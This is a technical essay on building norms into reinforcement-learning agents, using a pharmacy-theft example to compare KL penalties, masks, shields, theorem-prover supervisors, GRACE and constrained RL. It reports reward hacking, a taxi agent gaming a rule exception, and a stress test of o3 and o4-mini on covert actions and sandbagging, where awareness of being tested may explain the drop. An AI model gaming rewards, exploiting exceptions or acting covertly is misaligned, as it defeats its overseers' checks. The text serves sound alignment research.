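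Suppose the reward is heavy-tailed, and under the reference policy the probability of a reward above t is 1/t². Rewards above t then average 2t, so an agent that raises their probability to 10/t adds roughly 20 to its average reward for any large t. At t = 1,000, the agent gets such rewards 1 per cent of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it gets them 0.001 per cent of the time, and the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. As t grows, the divergence approaches zero but the gain stays at roughly 20. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy always achieves an average reward as high as we like with a divergence as small as we like. If the high rewards come from errors, that policy may be no more useful than the reference policy.

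The result is more encouraging when error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. Lowering β can then make true utility as high as we like. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

They then tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random text. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. Using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have moved the policy over 13 nats from the reference policy and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The results for these two models suggest that today's reward models may well be safe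 from this failure. The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them.

A norm on means is vulnerable to rare departures even when the reward contains no errors. Suppose one trip in 100,000 involves very valuable medicine. An agent that steals only on that trip barely increases its average divergence from honest customers. A limit on expected thefts had the same weakness, because the agent could reserve its permitted thefts for the most valuable trips.

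### Penalising unusual outcomes as well as unusual actions

Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the penalty. The first is to compare the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each combination of state and action. In one of their environments, an agent controls a diabetic patient's insulin and earns more reward for saving money. At each step it gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy, so the two policies' actions look very similar, but over time the patient's blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy covers these unusual states as well as the actions that lead to them.

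The second change is to replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

Here μ is the occupancy measure of each policy. Chi-squared divergence rises much faster than KL divergence when an agent does something very rare under the reference policy. In a single choice, an agent that always took an action with a reference probability of 1 per cent would have a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99. If the action were a hundred times rarer, the KL divergence would double to 9.2, while the chi-squared divergence would rise to 9,999.

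Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the designer's reward correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, a penalty based on chi-squared divergence gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. They tested the idea in five environments, training each method with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength (higher is better).

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
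|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Human feedback | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The ordinary KL penalty barely improved on the reference policy in pandemic control and did slightly worse than it in glucose control, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy beat the reference policy in both. With chatbots, an episode ends after one answer, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, and chi-squared had only a small advantage. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

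These improvements help catch strange behaviour, but they don't help distinguish theft from using the courier. The chi-squared penalty still depends only on how common a behaviour is, and it would discourage an unusual permitted action even more strongly than KL does. To compute occupancy in the pharmacy, the designer would also have to decide which facts belong in the state, such as whether the agent has paid.

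### Training without the term

Developers who train on human preferences still commonly use a reference policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the KL penalty as typical. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that direct preference optimisation also uses β to control the distance from a reference, although it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It is less clear how much an explicit penalty adds. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. At the same divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward.

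Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, omits it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point and does not need to be held close to it. The recipe also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, which removes one of the main reasons for the penalty. The trained model scored 50 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 47 for a comparable DeepSeek model that took twice as many training steps. The paper's breakdown attributes this result to other changes and gives no separate figure for removing the KL term.

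*UloRL* (2025) takes the same approach, and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the term may constrain training too much and notes that removing it also saves memory and computation. But practice is not settled. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a version of the term that compares only the two policies' correct answers. In the pharmacy, this would mean comparing how the agent and the customers get the medicine on the trips where they succeed. Theft accounts for 1.3 per cent of the customers' successful trips. Formally this is very close to a norm on means, because it leaves out how often the agent reaches its end. But its purpose is to preserve a model's abilities, and it still depends on what the reference policy usually did.

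Models can stay near their starting policy even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that had no such penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. Both methods learned the new tasks, but the models trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their earlier abilities. The researchers attribute this to the training being on-policy. The model learns from answers it has just produced, so each update shifts probability among things it was already fairly likely to do. They also prove that, under certain conditions and with a reward of only 0 or 1, training converges to the perfectly successful policy that is closest to the starting one in KL divergence.

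Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the KL term directly on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Performance on other tasks, including two sets of safety tests, fell by similarly small amounts with β at 0.05 and with no penalty, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. They also attribute the effect to on-policy data, but found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting, which Shenfeld and colleagues had proposed as a general law, did not always hold.

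These results suggest that an agent tends to keep habits that don't reduce its reward. If paying and stealing both always work and the reward is 1 for getting the medicine, Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem implies that the agent will keep paying 94 times as often as it steals. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds in its model that, without a KL term, the policy collapses onto the successful strategies that were most likely at the start, which would make the agent always pay. But in the original example, queueing fails one time in five, so the only policy that always gets the medicine is to steal every time. Without a KL term, nothing in the objective penalizes the agent for adopting that policy.

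### The five tests applied to a reference policy

When paying and stealing are equally efficient, the agent nearly always pays, because customers do. It would prefer paying just as strongly over using an equally good courier, so its preference for paying over stealing has little to do with the norm.

A penalty for departing from a reference policy stops preventing theft once the medicine is valuable enough. Even for an agent that always steals, the KL penalty is only 5 × log 100, or about 23 points, however much the medicine is worth. The designer can make the reference policy depend on the situation, so that theft is more common in emergencies than when a buyer offers a high price, but a large enough offer still outweighs the penalty. Unlike several other devices, the penalty doesn't count violations, so it gives the agent no reason to steal a repair tool to prevent two accidental thefts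 later. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if every action has nonzero probability under the reference policy, every action keeps nonzero probability in the trained one. Only a reference probability of exactly zero would rule theft out, and the penalty would then work as a mask.

After a violation, the agent follows whatever people in that situation usually do. Suppose nine in ten honest customers who find an unpaid box in their bag go back and pay, which lowers their reward by 3. With β at 5, the agent would go back 83 per cent of the time. But the people who leave with unpaid boxes include thieves, who don't go back. If one card payment in a hundred fails, slightly more than half of the people with unpaid boxes are thieves, and an agent that learned from all of them would go back only 30 per cent of the time. The designer could leave the thieves out of the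 data, but would need to identify them first. The objective also treats the original theft only as unusual, not as wrong.

The reference policy is best at covering acts that nobody labelled in advance, such as altering the pharmacy's records, provided that they are rare among the people it imitates. However, it does not group altering a record with carrying a box out unpaid as theft, so staying close to it would equally penalize a new but honest way of paying.

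The term is part of how the agent chooses, because it affects the probability of every action, and its effect remains in the trained policy without a monitor. It can also make the agent copy customers even when their habits don't serve its goal. At V = 3, an agent that is forbidden to steal should stay at home, but this one still queues on 91 per cent of trips and steals on 2 per cent.

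## Can a norm be a separate step of reasoning about permitted means?

A designer can also put the norm in a separate component that works out which means are permitted before the agent picks the most efficient of them. This component would supply the normative element of Parsons's unit act, which has no counterpart in a Markov decision process. In the pharmacy example, it would contain a rule against theft, an account of what counts as theft, and any exceptions. It would output "queue or leave", and the agent would choose between them by expected return.

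Some designs use a theorem prover for this step. Others leave it to a language model, which reasons in words from written rules.

### The normative supervisor

Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori introduced the normative supervisor in 2021. This program reasons about each situation as the agent meets it, whereas a shield enforces a formula that the designer fixed beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) explains how it works. In the pharmacy, the steps would be as follows.

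1. A labelling function turns the current state into facts, such as *unpaid* or *emergency*. The supervisor needs no model of what will happen next.
2. The program combines these facts with the designer's norms in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations in which most rules hold only until a stronger rule or an exception defeats them.
3. It adds the constraint that the agent can take only one action at a time, so a duty to do one thing rules out everything else.
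4. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions the norms forbid.
5. The agent chooses the best of the remaining actions.

The norms themselves could be

$$\textit{carry out}\wedge\textit{unpaid}\;\to_C\;\textit{theft},\qquad \Rightarrow_O\;\neg\textit{theft},\qquad \textit{emergency}\;\leadsto_O\;\textit{theft}$$

Taking a box out without paying for it always counts as theft. The agent ought not to steal unless something defeats that rule. An emergency, such as a patient who will die by morning, defeats it but doesn't create a duty to steal. The medicine's value, V, is not part of these rules, so a buyer's high offer makes no difference.

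Even simple exceptions require rules about what counts as what. Neufeld's example is a traffic rule that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. A program can treat the permission as an exception only if it also has the rule that turning right counts as proceeding.

Sometimes every available action breaks a norm, as in the closing-time example, where masks left the pharmacy agent to choose at random. The supervisor instead scores each action by how much of the normative system it violates and returns the one that violates the least.

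### Benevolent Pac-Man

Neufeld tested the supervisor on a small version of Pac-Man, a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost. The norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent at all times. Under two further rules, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. One agent trained on the game alone. Others also received a penalty during training whenever the prover found their action forbidden. Each agent then played 1,000 test games with the supervisor on and off.

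| Training | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | Off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Game only | On | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Game and penalties | Off | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Game and penalties | On | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor stopped the first agent from eating ghosts, but that agent then won fewer than half of its games. It had learned its policy in a game where it could eat ghosts, and the supervisor removed that option only when Pac-Man tried to use it. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back because it detects only at the boundary that the road crosses private land. The pharmacy agent that found the medicine cabinet locked had the same problem. Training with penalties and then keeping the supervisor on worked best. Pac-Man ate only one ghost in those 1,000 games, by accident, when he ran into it just as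 he swallowed the pellet that makes ghosts edible.

In a larger maze with two ghosts, supervision reduced performance much less. The agent trained on the game alone won about 91 per cent of its games with or without the supervisor, and the supervisor cut the number of ghosts it ate from 1.67 to 0.04 per game. Neufeld thinks the remaining violations mostly happened when two edible ghosts trapped Pac-Man and it had to eat one of them.

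Neufeld added a rule that permitted Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. With the supervisor on, the agent trained on the game alone ate 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. An agent that had to learn the new norms from penalties took no account of the permission, because its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. Once it had a separate feature for each colour, it ate blue ghosts, but it also ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. If a norm has its own component, the designer can change the rule there without changing the trained policy.

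### Duties after a violation

A supervisor that selects actions can handle many duties that arise after a violation. It guided the travelling merchant correctly through the dangerous areas where a shield's single formula failed. In the pharmacy, being outside with an unpaid box is a fact about the state, so "go back and pay" can be an ordinary conditional rule.

Neufeld reports a problem with using the prover's conclusions as penalties. Suppose that at closing time the agent can pay for a box, put it back or walk out with it. It ought to pay, and if it doesn't pay, it ought to put the box back. The prover can derive the second duty only if the facts include that the agent won't pay, which the designer can add. But the agent can take only one action, so the duty to pay implies that putting the box back and walking out are both forbidden. This implication is strict and defeats the duty to put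 the box back. Both actions then receive the same penalty, and the agent never learns that putting the box back is better. Neufeld suggests grading the penalties by how much of the normative system an action violates. The later restraining bolts, which have a separate penalty for each norm, do something similar.

Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies have the fewest violations, since doubling every penalty doubles every policy's total. But an agent that adds the penalties to its other rewards still needs a penalty weight large enough to outweigh theft's advantage of 0.2V + 3.

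In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) do the reasoning in answer set programming, which policy fixes also use. The designer writes obligations as weak constraints, which a solution may break for a penalty, and the solver minimises the penalty at the most important level before it considers the next. One of their test cases is a set of rules for cottages. There must be no fence, but if there is one it must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. Hatschka and colleagues treat the rule about white fences as a way of making the best of a violation, because reading it as an exception would make a white fence acceptable. They let the seaside exception cancel both duties. They also used their encoding to filter Pac-Man's actions, and report performance comparable to that of earlier work, with results they consider ethically preferable.

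### GRACE and the flattening problem

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, give a general argument for a separate component. They say current AI agents have a "flattening problem", because a single policy has to contain the pursuit of the goal, the norms, and whatever reconciles the two. Nobody can then tell on what grounds the agent decided, and people affected by the decision have no specific rule to dispute. Norms that exist only implicitly in a policy also tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, and verifying them requires verifying the whole policy.

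Their design, GRACE, splits the agent into three modules:

$$\Phi=\mathrm{Moral}(o),\qquad a'=\mathrm{Decide}(\Phi,o),\qquad a=\mathrm{Guard}(a',\Phi,o)$$

The moral module derives Φ, the set of permitted act types, from an observation o. The decision-making module, which contains the original agent, proposes the action a′ that best serves the goal within those types. The guard checks the proposal and either lets it through or sends it back.

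Act types connect the modules. A primitive action is something the agent can do directly, such as generating the next token or dialing a number. An act type is a logical condition on whole courses of action and their effects, such as "report the risk of harm". Jahn and colleagues draw on Davidson's point that one movement can be described in several ways, so GRACE applies norms to act types instead of bare movements.

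### The therapy assistant

The moral module uses a logic of reasons developed by the philosopher John Horty. Its rules are defaults, which link a kind of fact to an act type that the fact favours. A priority order settles conflicts between defaults, where someone has supplied one. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two defaults:

- If information is private, protect it.
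- If the patient expresses a wish, follow it. (This has priority over protecting information.)

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private and they have expressed no wish, so the moral module permits only conduct that protects the location. The assistant can't alert anyone effectively and does nothing. A moral advisor, such as a supervisor or a committee, then objects that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds a third default, "if harm is foreseeable, report it", and ranks it above protecting information, the only default that had applied.

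Next, the patient sends the same message and asks the assistant not to intervene. All three defaults now apply. The default to report the risk defeats the default to protect the location, because the advisor's correction ranked reporting higher. But nobody has ranked reporting against following the patient's wishes, so the moral module permits either. The decision-making module chooses to report, because that best serves its goal of providing good therapy, and proposes a phone call. The guard would reject the call if, for instance, the number did not belong to an emergency service.

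The reasoning is easy to follow, and its gaps are easy to see. When the priorities leave a choice open, the agent chooses the most efficient option. In the example, this leaves the hardest question, whether to override the wishes of someone who may be about to die, to the module that pursues the goal. Jahn and colleagues present this as useful flexibility, since that module can estimate how serious the danger is. But an assistant whose goal was to keep patients using the service might well decide differently.

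The guard's test also looks too weak as defined, because an action needs to fit only one permitted act type to pass. Suppose the assistant ought to keep a patient's address private and follow the patient's wish to change the subject. A reply that changed the subject but revealed the address would seem to pass. The designer could fix this by combining compatible duties into a single act type.

Jahn and colleagues use these cases to illustrate the design and leave its evaluation to later work. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably agents comply, and how well the system takes advice from real people.

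### A delivery across a bridge

An earlier implementation, described in Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, gives some idea of how such an agent could learn. A delivery agent operates in a simulated world with two shores and a narrow bridge. People walk about and sometimes fall into the river, where they drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent can also knock people off the bridge by colliding with them. It has to learn that a person on the bridge is a reason not to push and that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. A rule-based program acts as the moral advisor and corrects the agent.

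A shield could enforce the duty not to push anyone, because that duty is a prohibition. A rescue takes a series of steps that nobody has listed, so Dargasz treats it as a second task that the agent needs training to do. This adds to the devices considered so far, most of which are better at stopping an agent than at getting it to do something.

Dargasz tested whether the agent could learn its reasons from corrections and then act on the obligations it inferred. In further experiments, Dargasz added chance events and a larger world, and compared the agent with one that learned moral and practical rewards as separate objectives. Dargasz calls the initial results promising but reports limitations in the architecture and the implementation. The moral advisor was a program, so the tests don't show how the agent would handle inconsistent advice from people.

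If the agent learns to rank rescuing above not pushing, it may push one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning. Dargasz considers this arguably justifiable, but a side constraint of Nozick's kind forbids it. With the opposite ranking, the same architecture would respect the constraint.

### The taxi that waited for evening

In GRACE, one moral advisor makes the final decision. Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, allows several parties to disagree. Each party has a model, called an avatar, that contains that party's arguments about when a norm applies.

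In one example, a norm forbids an autonomous taxi to stop on the road. The taxi company's avatar contains the argument that taxis need to pick people up, which defeats the norm. The law enforcement avatar contains the argument that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the company's argument and so restores the norm. The program first accepts arguments that nothing attacks, then any argument that the accepted ones fully defend. If the norm survives and the taxi has stopped on the road, the agent receives a violation signal, separate from its reward.

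The agent learns to predict both reward and violations. Suppose a customer is waiting, there is a parking space nearby and the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop here | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 | 80 | 1 |

The agent keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then takes the one with the highest reward, so it drives on at 50.

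Alcaraz trained the taxi for two million steps on a 10 × 10 grid. It then scored 77 points, when an agent that broke no norms could score at most 79. In a second version, the taxi lost no points for time until it had picked up its passenger, and it scored the maximum of 140.5 without any violations. It did this by waiting until evening to pick up the passenger, because a taxi with a passenger in the evening counted as late, and the rules allowed a late taxi to speed.

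Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and devotes part of the thesis to reducing it. It could do much more harm in the pharmacy example. Suppose the rule against theft has an exception for emergencies. At V = 10, taking the medicine is worth 9 and queueing is worth 4. If waiting until the patient is in danger reduces the value of taking the medicine by less than 5, the agent will wait and then take it legitimately. The agent has broken no norm, so increasing the norm's importance wouldn't help. The designer would need to add that the exception doesn't apply to emergencies the agent allowed to develop.

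The thesis also criticises the normative supervisor for checking only the next action, because an agent may choose something legal now that makes a later violation unavoidable. Predicting violations avoids this problem but changes the role of the reasoning. Alcaraz removes the avatars after training, partly to keep each party's arguments private, and the taxi then chooses by its learned estimates alone. The reasoning determines what the taxi learns during training but no longer takes place when the taxi decides.

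### Reasoning in words

A language model can reason about norms without a formal logic or a theorem prover. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in December 2024, developers write a specification of what the model may and may not do. They train the model on examples of reasoning that refer to the specification, and then reward answers that comply with it. The model learns to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers, even if the specification isn't in the conversation. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so the reasoning is a separate step only in that it comes first.

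In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on principles that ruled out covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tried the models in more than 180 environments that differed from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

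These large reductions concern the choice of means, since the models could often have completed their tasks covertly. But the models' written reasoning often included references to possible testing. The researchers found that this awareness made covert action less likely and that unawareness made it more likely, and they could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement. A model that avoids covert action only when it is aware of a possible test hasn't adopted a norm against covert action. Both models also date from 2025, and the rates may not hold for newer ones.

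### What the extra step leaves to others

Someone has to supply the rules and rank them, and even a short list can go wrong. In the doctoral dissertation *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) recalls Isaac Asimov's story of a robot sent to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. Its duty to obey and its duty to protect itself balance exactly, so it circles the deposit endlessly. Learning from corrections reduces the work of specifying rules, as does the algorithm in the "Pinocchio" thesis that extracts exceptions to known norms from records of behaviour. But a correction can be applied too broadly. After a correction in one case of threatened self-harm, GRACE's therapy assistant would rank reporting above privacy for any foreseeable harm, perhaps including a patient's plan to go climbing without a helmet.

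Someone has to decide what the norms are, wherever they are placed. A separate component has the advantage of putting that decision in writing, where other people can find it and object to it.

Applying the rules may be as hard as the original problem. A designer can add a rule that altering the pharmacy's records counts as theft, but only after thinking of it. Jahn and colleagues accept that matching primitive actions to act types is difficult when outcomes are uncertain, and may raise further philosophical questions. Still, their architecture separates the question of whether theft is permitted from whether a particular act is theft, so people can correct one answer without changing the other. A language model has an advantage with the second question because it has learned the word "theft" from a wide range of uses, but it may also settle on whichever reading suits its task.

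A separate reasoning step still needs a way to make the agent comply with its conclusions. The normative supervisor does this by removing actions, as a mask does, and Jahn and colleagues say that the guard in GRACE may amount to a shield. But the guard is only a safeguard, because GRACE also passes the permitted act types to the decision-making module, with the reasons for them if the designer wishes, so that module can plan with the norms from the start. The Pac-Man results support using both methods, and Neufeld concludes that filtering actions and training on the prover's conclusions are each "effective, albeit flawed", and work best together.

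The stated reasons may also differ from those that produced the choice. This problem is limited with a prover, because the proof determines which actions the agent may take. It therefore explains why the pharmacy agent didn't steal, although not why the agent queued instead of leaving. The problem is more serious with a language model, because training also shapes the written reasoning, which could give a respectable argument for something the model would have done anyway. The stress test relied on reading that reasoning, and its researchers warn that this will become less reliable if models' reasoning departs further from ordinary English.

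### The separate step and the five tests

When paying and stealing are equally efficient, a rule against theft means the agent must choose paying over stealing. The rule also lets the agent use the courier, whereas a reference policy treated the courier exactly like theft because customers rarely used either.

With a prover, the norm holds however valuable the medicine becomes, because the time saved by stealing never enters the reasoning about whether stealing is permitted. This is close to what Raz meant by an exclusionary reason. The prover also classes an action as simply forbidden, so it avoids Knoks and Slavkovik's objection that rewards only come in degrees. The supervisor would forbid stealing the repair tool to prevent two later thefts, because it evaluates the present action, whereas Alcaraz's agent would steal the tool to minimise expected violations. A model trained by deliberative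 alignment can still make an exception for a valuable enough end.

The supervisor does well after a violation because it can keep the original norm in force, derive a further duty from the facts and find the least bad action when none complies. It loses some of this ability when its conclusions become penalties. GRACE could include a default for returning stolen goods, but its published cases don't cover such duties.

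GRACE comes closest to applying norms to act types, because its moral module deals only with act types. Its success depends on the match between act types and primitive actions, which Jahn and colleagues leave largely open. Language models are the most promising way to make this match for acts that nobody described in advance.

Whether the norm is part of the agent's own choice depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is the prover and the learner together, it applies the norm to its choice of means before it considers efficiency, much as Parsons described. If the agent is only the learner, an added supervisor is part of its situation. At V = 3, a learner trained without the norm would still go to the pharmacy to steal, and would have to come home with nothing. Deliberative alignment avoids this division because the same model reasons about the rules and acts, provided that its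 reasoning guides its actions.

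## If one placement can be rewritten as another, does the choice matter?

Even a separate reasoning step needs a device such as a mask or a penalty to carry out its conclusions. So one could object that if designers can turn each device into another by changing a few terms in a formula, the choice between them is only a matter of notation, and asking where in the agent the norm belongs is pointless.

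The conversions are real, and most of them take only a line or two of algebra.

### Converting one device into another

As the penalty p grows, a penalised agent comes to choose exactly as a masked agent does. With Q(a) for an action's value and N(a) marking violations, as before:

$$\lim_{p\to\infty}\;\arg\max_a\,\big[Q(a)-p\,N(a)\big]\;=\;\arg\max_{a:\,N(a)=0}Q(a)$$

In the pharmacy, the two agents agree once p exceeds 0.2V + 3. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result for systems without chance events. Any large enough finite penalty for entering the states a designer wants to rule out makes every optimal controller avoid them whenever it can, and still do the task as well as that restriction allows.

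A mask is also a special case of a reference policy. An action with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the best policy, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β shrinks towards zero, the agent concentrates on the most valuable of the remaining actions. So a reference policy split evenly between queueing and leaving, with a tiny β, gives the same choices as a mask on theft.

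The KL term itself is mostly a reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) writes the objective out as a sum over actions, and splitting the logarithm in that sum gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q(a)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\big]+\beta H(\pi)$$

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. With β at 5 and the customers from the previous example, the added reward is −0.3 for queueing, −15 for leaving and −23 for theft. Theft therefore has a penalty of 22.7 relative to queueing, which is why theft overtook queueing when V was just under 99.

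The entropy bonus is harder to rewrite as an ordinary reward, because it depends on the whole policy rather than on any one action. *Will it Blend?* (2018) points out that an ordinary reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas an objective with a KL term may not have one. Without the bonus, the pharmacy agent would never steal at V = 10 and always steal at V = 100, but with it the agent steals on some trips at both values.

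An algorithm can turn a ceiling on expected violations into a penalty by finding the right multiplier. At V = 10 with a ceiling of 0.1, the multiplier is 5. Queueing is then worth 4, and theft is worth 9 − 5 = 4. The agent is indifferent between them, so under the penalty, stealing on every trip is as good as stealing on one trip in ten. The designer still needs the ceiling to rule out stealing on every trip.

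*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed weights make the reward single out the right policy. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Suppose each step at the base earns 1 point and each step in a region earns that region's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most the map allows. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward doesn't distinguish the right policy from the others. The paper's solution is to keep adjusting the weights while the agent runs and to include them in its state, so that each weight records how far the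 agent has fallen behind in that region.

Other penalties do give the right mixture. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) penalizes only the excess over the ceiling and proves that this gives the same solutions as the constrained problem if the penalty is at least as large as the multiplier. A penalty of 6 per theft above the ceiling makes the pharmacy agent steal on exactly 10 per cent of trips. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, usually match the constraint only as their weight goes to infinity. With a weight of 100 on the squared excess, the agent steals on 12.5 per cent of trips. But both penalties apply to the policy's average, so neither is a reward for a single step.

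Adding memory avoids this. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the running total of costs to the agent's state and penalises any run in which the total exceeds the limit. A version by Sootla and colleagues, described in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has used up its allowed cost.

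*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes the simplest and most general conversion. If the goal is a particular policy that doesn't randomise or depend on the past, a designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. So for any norm that produces such a policy, there is a reward that produces the same policy. But the designer has to know the right action in every state beforehand. For example, a reward of 1 for queueing is correct at V = 10, but at V = 3 it makes the agent go out and queue when it should stay at home.

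### Raising the value of the medicine

Each of these conversions holds for a particular situation, and we can test them by changing that situation. Suppose a designer sets up each device so that theft is rare or absent when the medicine's value, V, is 10. V then rises to 100. The agent learns again with the new value and the same settings, and no accidents occur.

| Device as set at V = 10 | Trips with theft at V = 10 | Trips with theft at V = 100 |
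|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Charge of 6 on thefts above a ceiling of 0.1 | 10% | 100% |
| Ceiling of 0.1 with an adjusting multiplier | 10% | 10% |
| Mask on taking without paying | 0% | 0% |
| Shield against leaving with an unpaid box | 0% | 0% |
| Reference policy with 1% theft, β = 5 | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Reference policy with no theft | 0% | 0% |
| Prover that removes forbidden actions | 0% | 0% |

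When the medicine's value V is 10, the agent behaves the same under the penalty as under the mask. At V = 100 the two produce different behavior, because a penalty matches a mask only if it exceeds 0.2V + 3. A designer who converts the mask into a penalty at V = 10 therefore builds the medicine's old value into the norm. The adjusting multiplier avoids this by repeating the conversion, but the agent steals in about 20 rounds of training while the multiplier rises from 5 to 23.

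The same thing can happen when the medicine's value doesn't change. At V = 30, theft's advantage is 9, so a penalty of 10 is enough to prevent it. If the shop starts to run out one time in four instead of one time in five, the advantage rises to 10.5 and the agent steals.

A defender of the objection can answer that the designer should simply choose a new penalty. This is easy with one norm and a known change, but it takes many more training runs with several norms. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) searched for penalty weights that would make an agent reach a goal while meeting behavioural requirements, such as staying out of lava. The search took 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three. Once the lava requirement was included, most of the resulting policies either broke it or did badly at reaching the goal.

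Another answer is to set a very large penalty at the start. Massiani and colleagues proved that larger penalties do no harm to optimal behaviour, and they cite a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed constrained policy optimisation. But they warn that in practice a very large penalty can hamper exploration and make the problem numerically difficult. Their proof also doesn't cover chance events, which matter a great deal in the pharmacy.

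### Accidents, new means and removal

If the card reader can fail, a very large penalty on unpaid boxes keeps the agent at home, whereas the mask on deliberate theft still lets it queue. A designer could make the agent behave the same way under both by penalising only the decision to steal, but that would be a different norm, and the original conversion did not show that it was needed.

The mask and the reference policy that gives theft zero probability lead to the same choices when the only options are queueing, stealing and leaving, but they can differ when a new option appears. If an honest option such as a courier service opens, the mask lets the agent use it, but the reference policy rules it out if no customer has ever used one. If the new option is a dishonest one that nobody has labelled, such as altering the records, the reference policy does better because the mask allows it.

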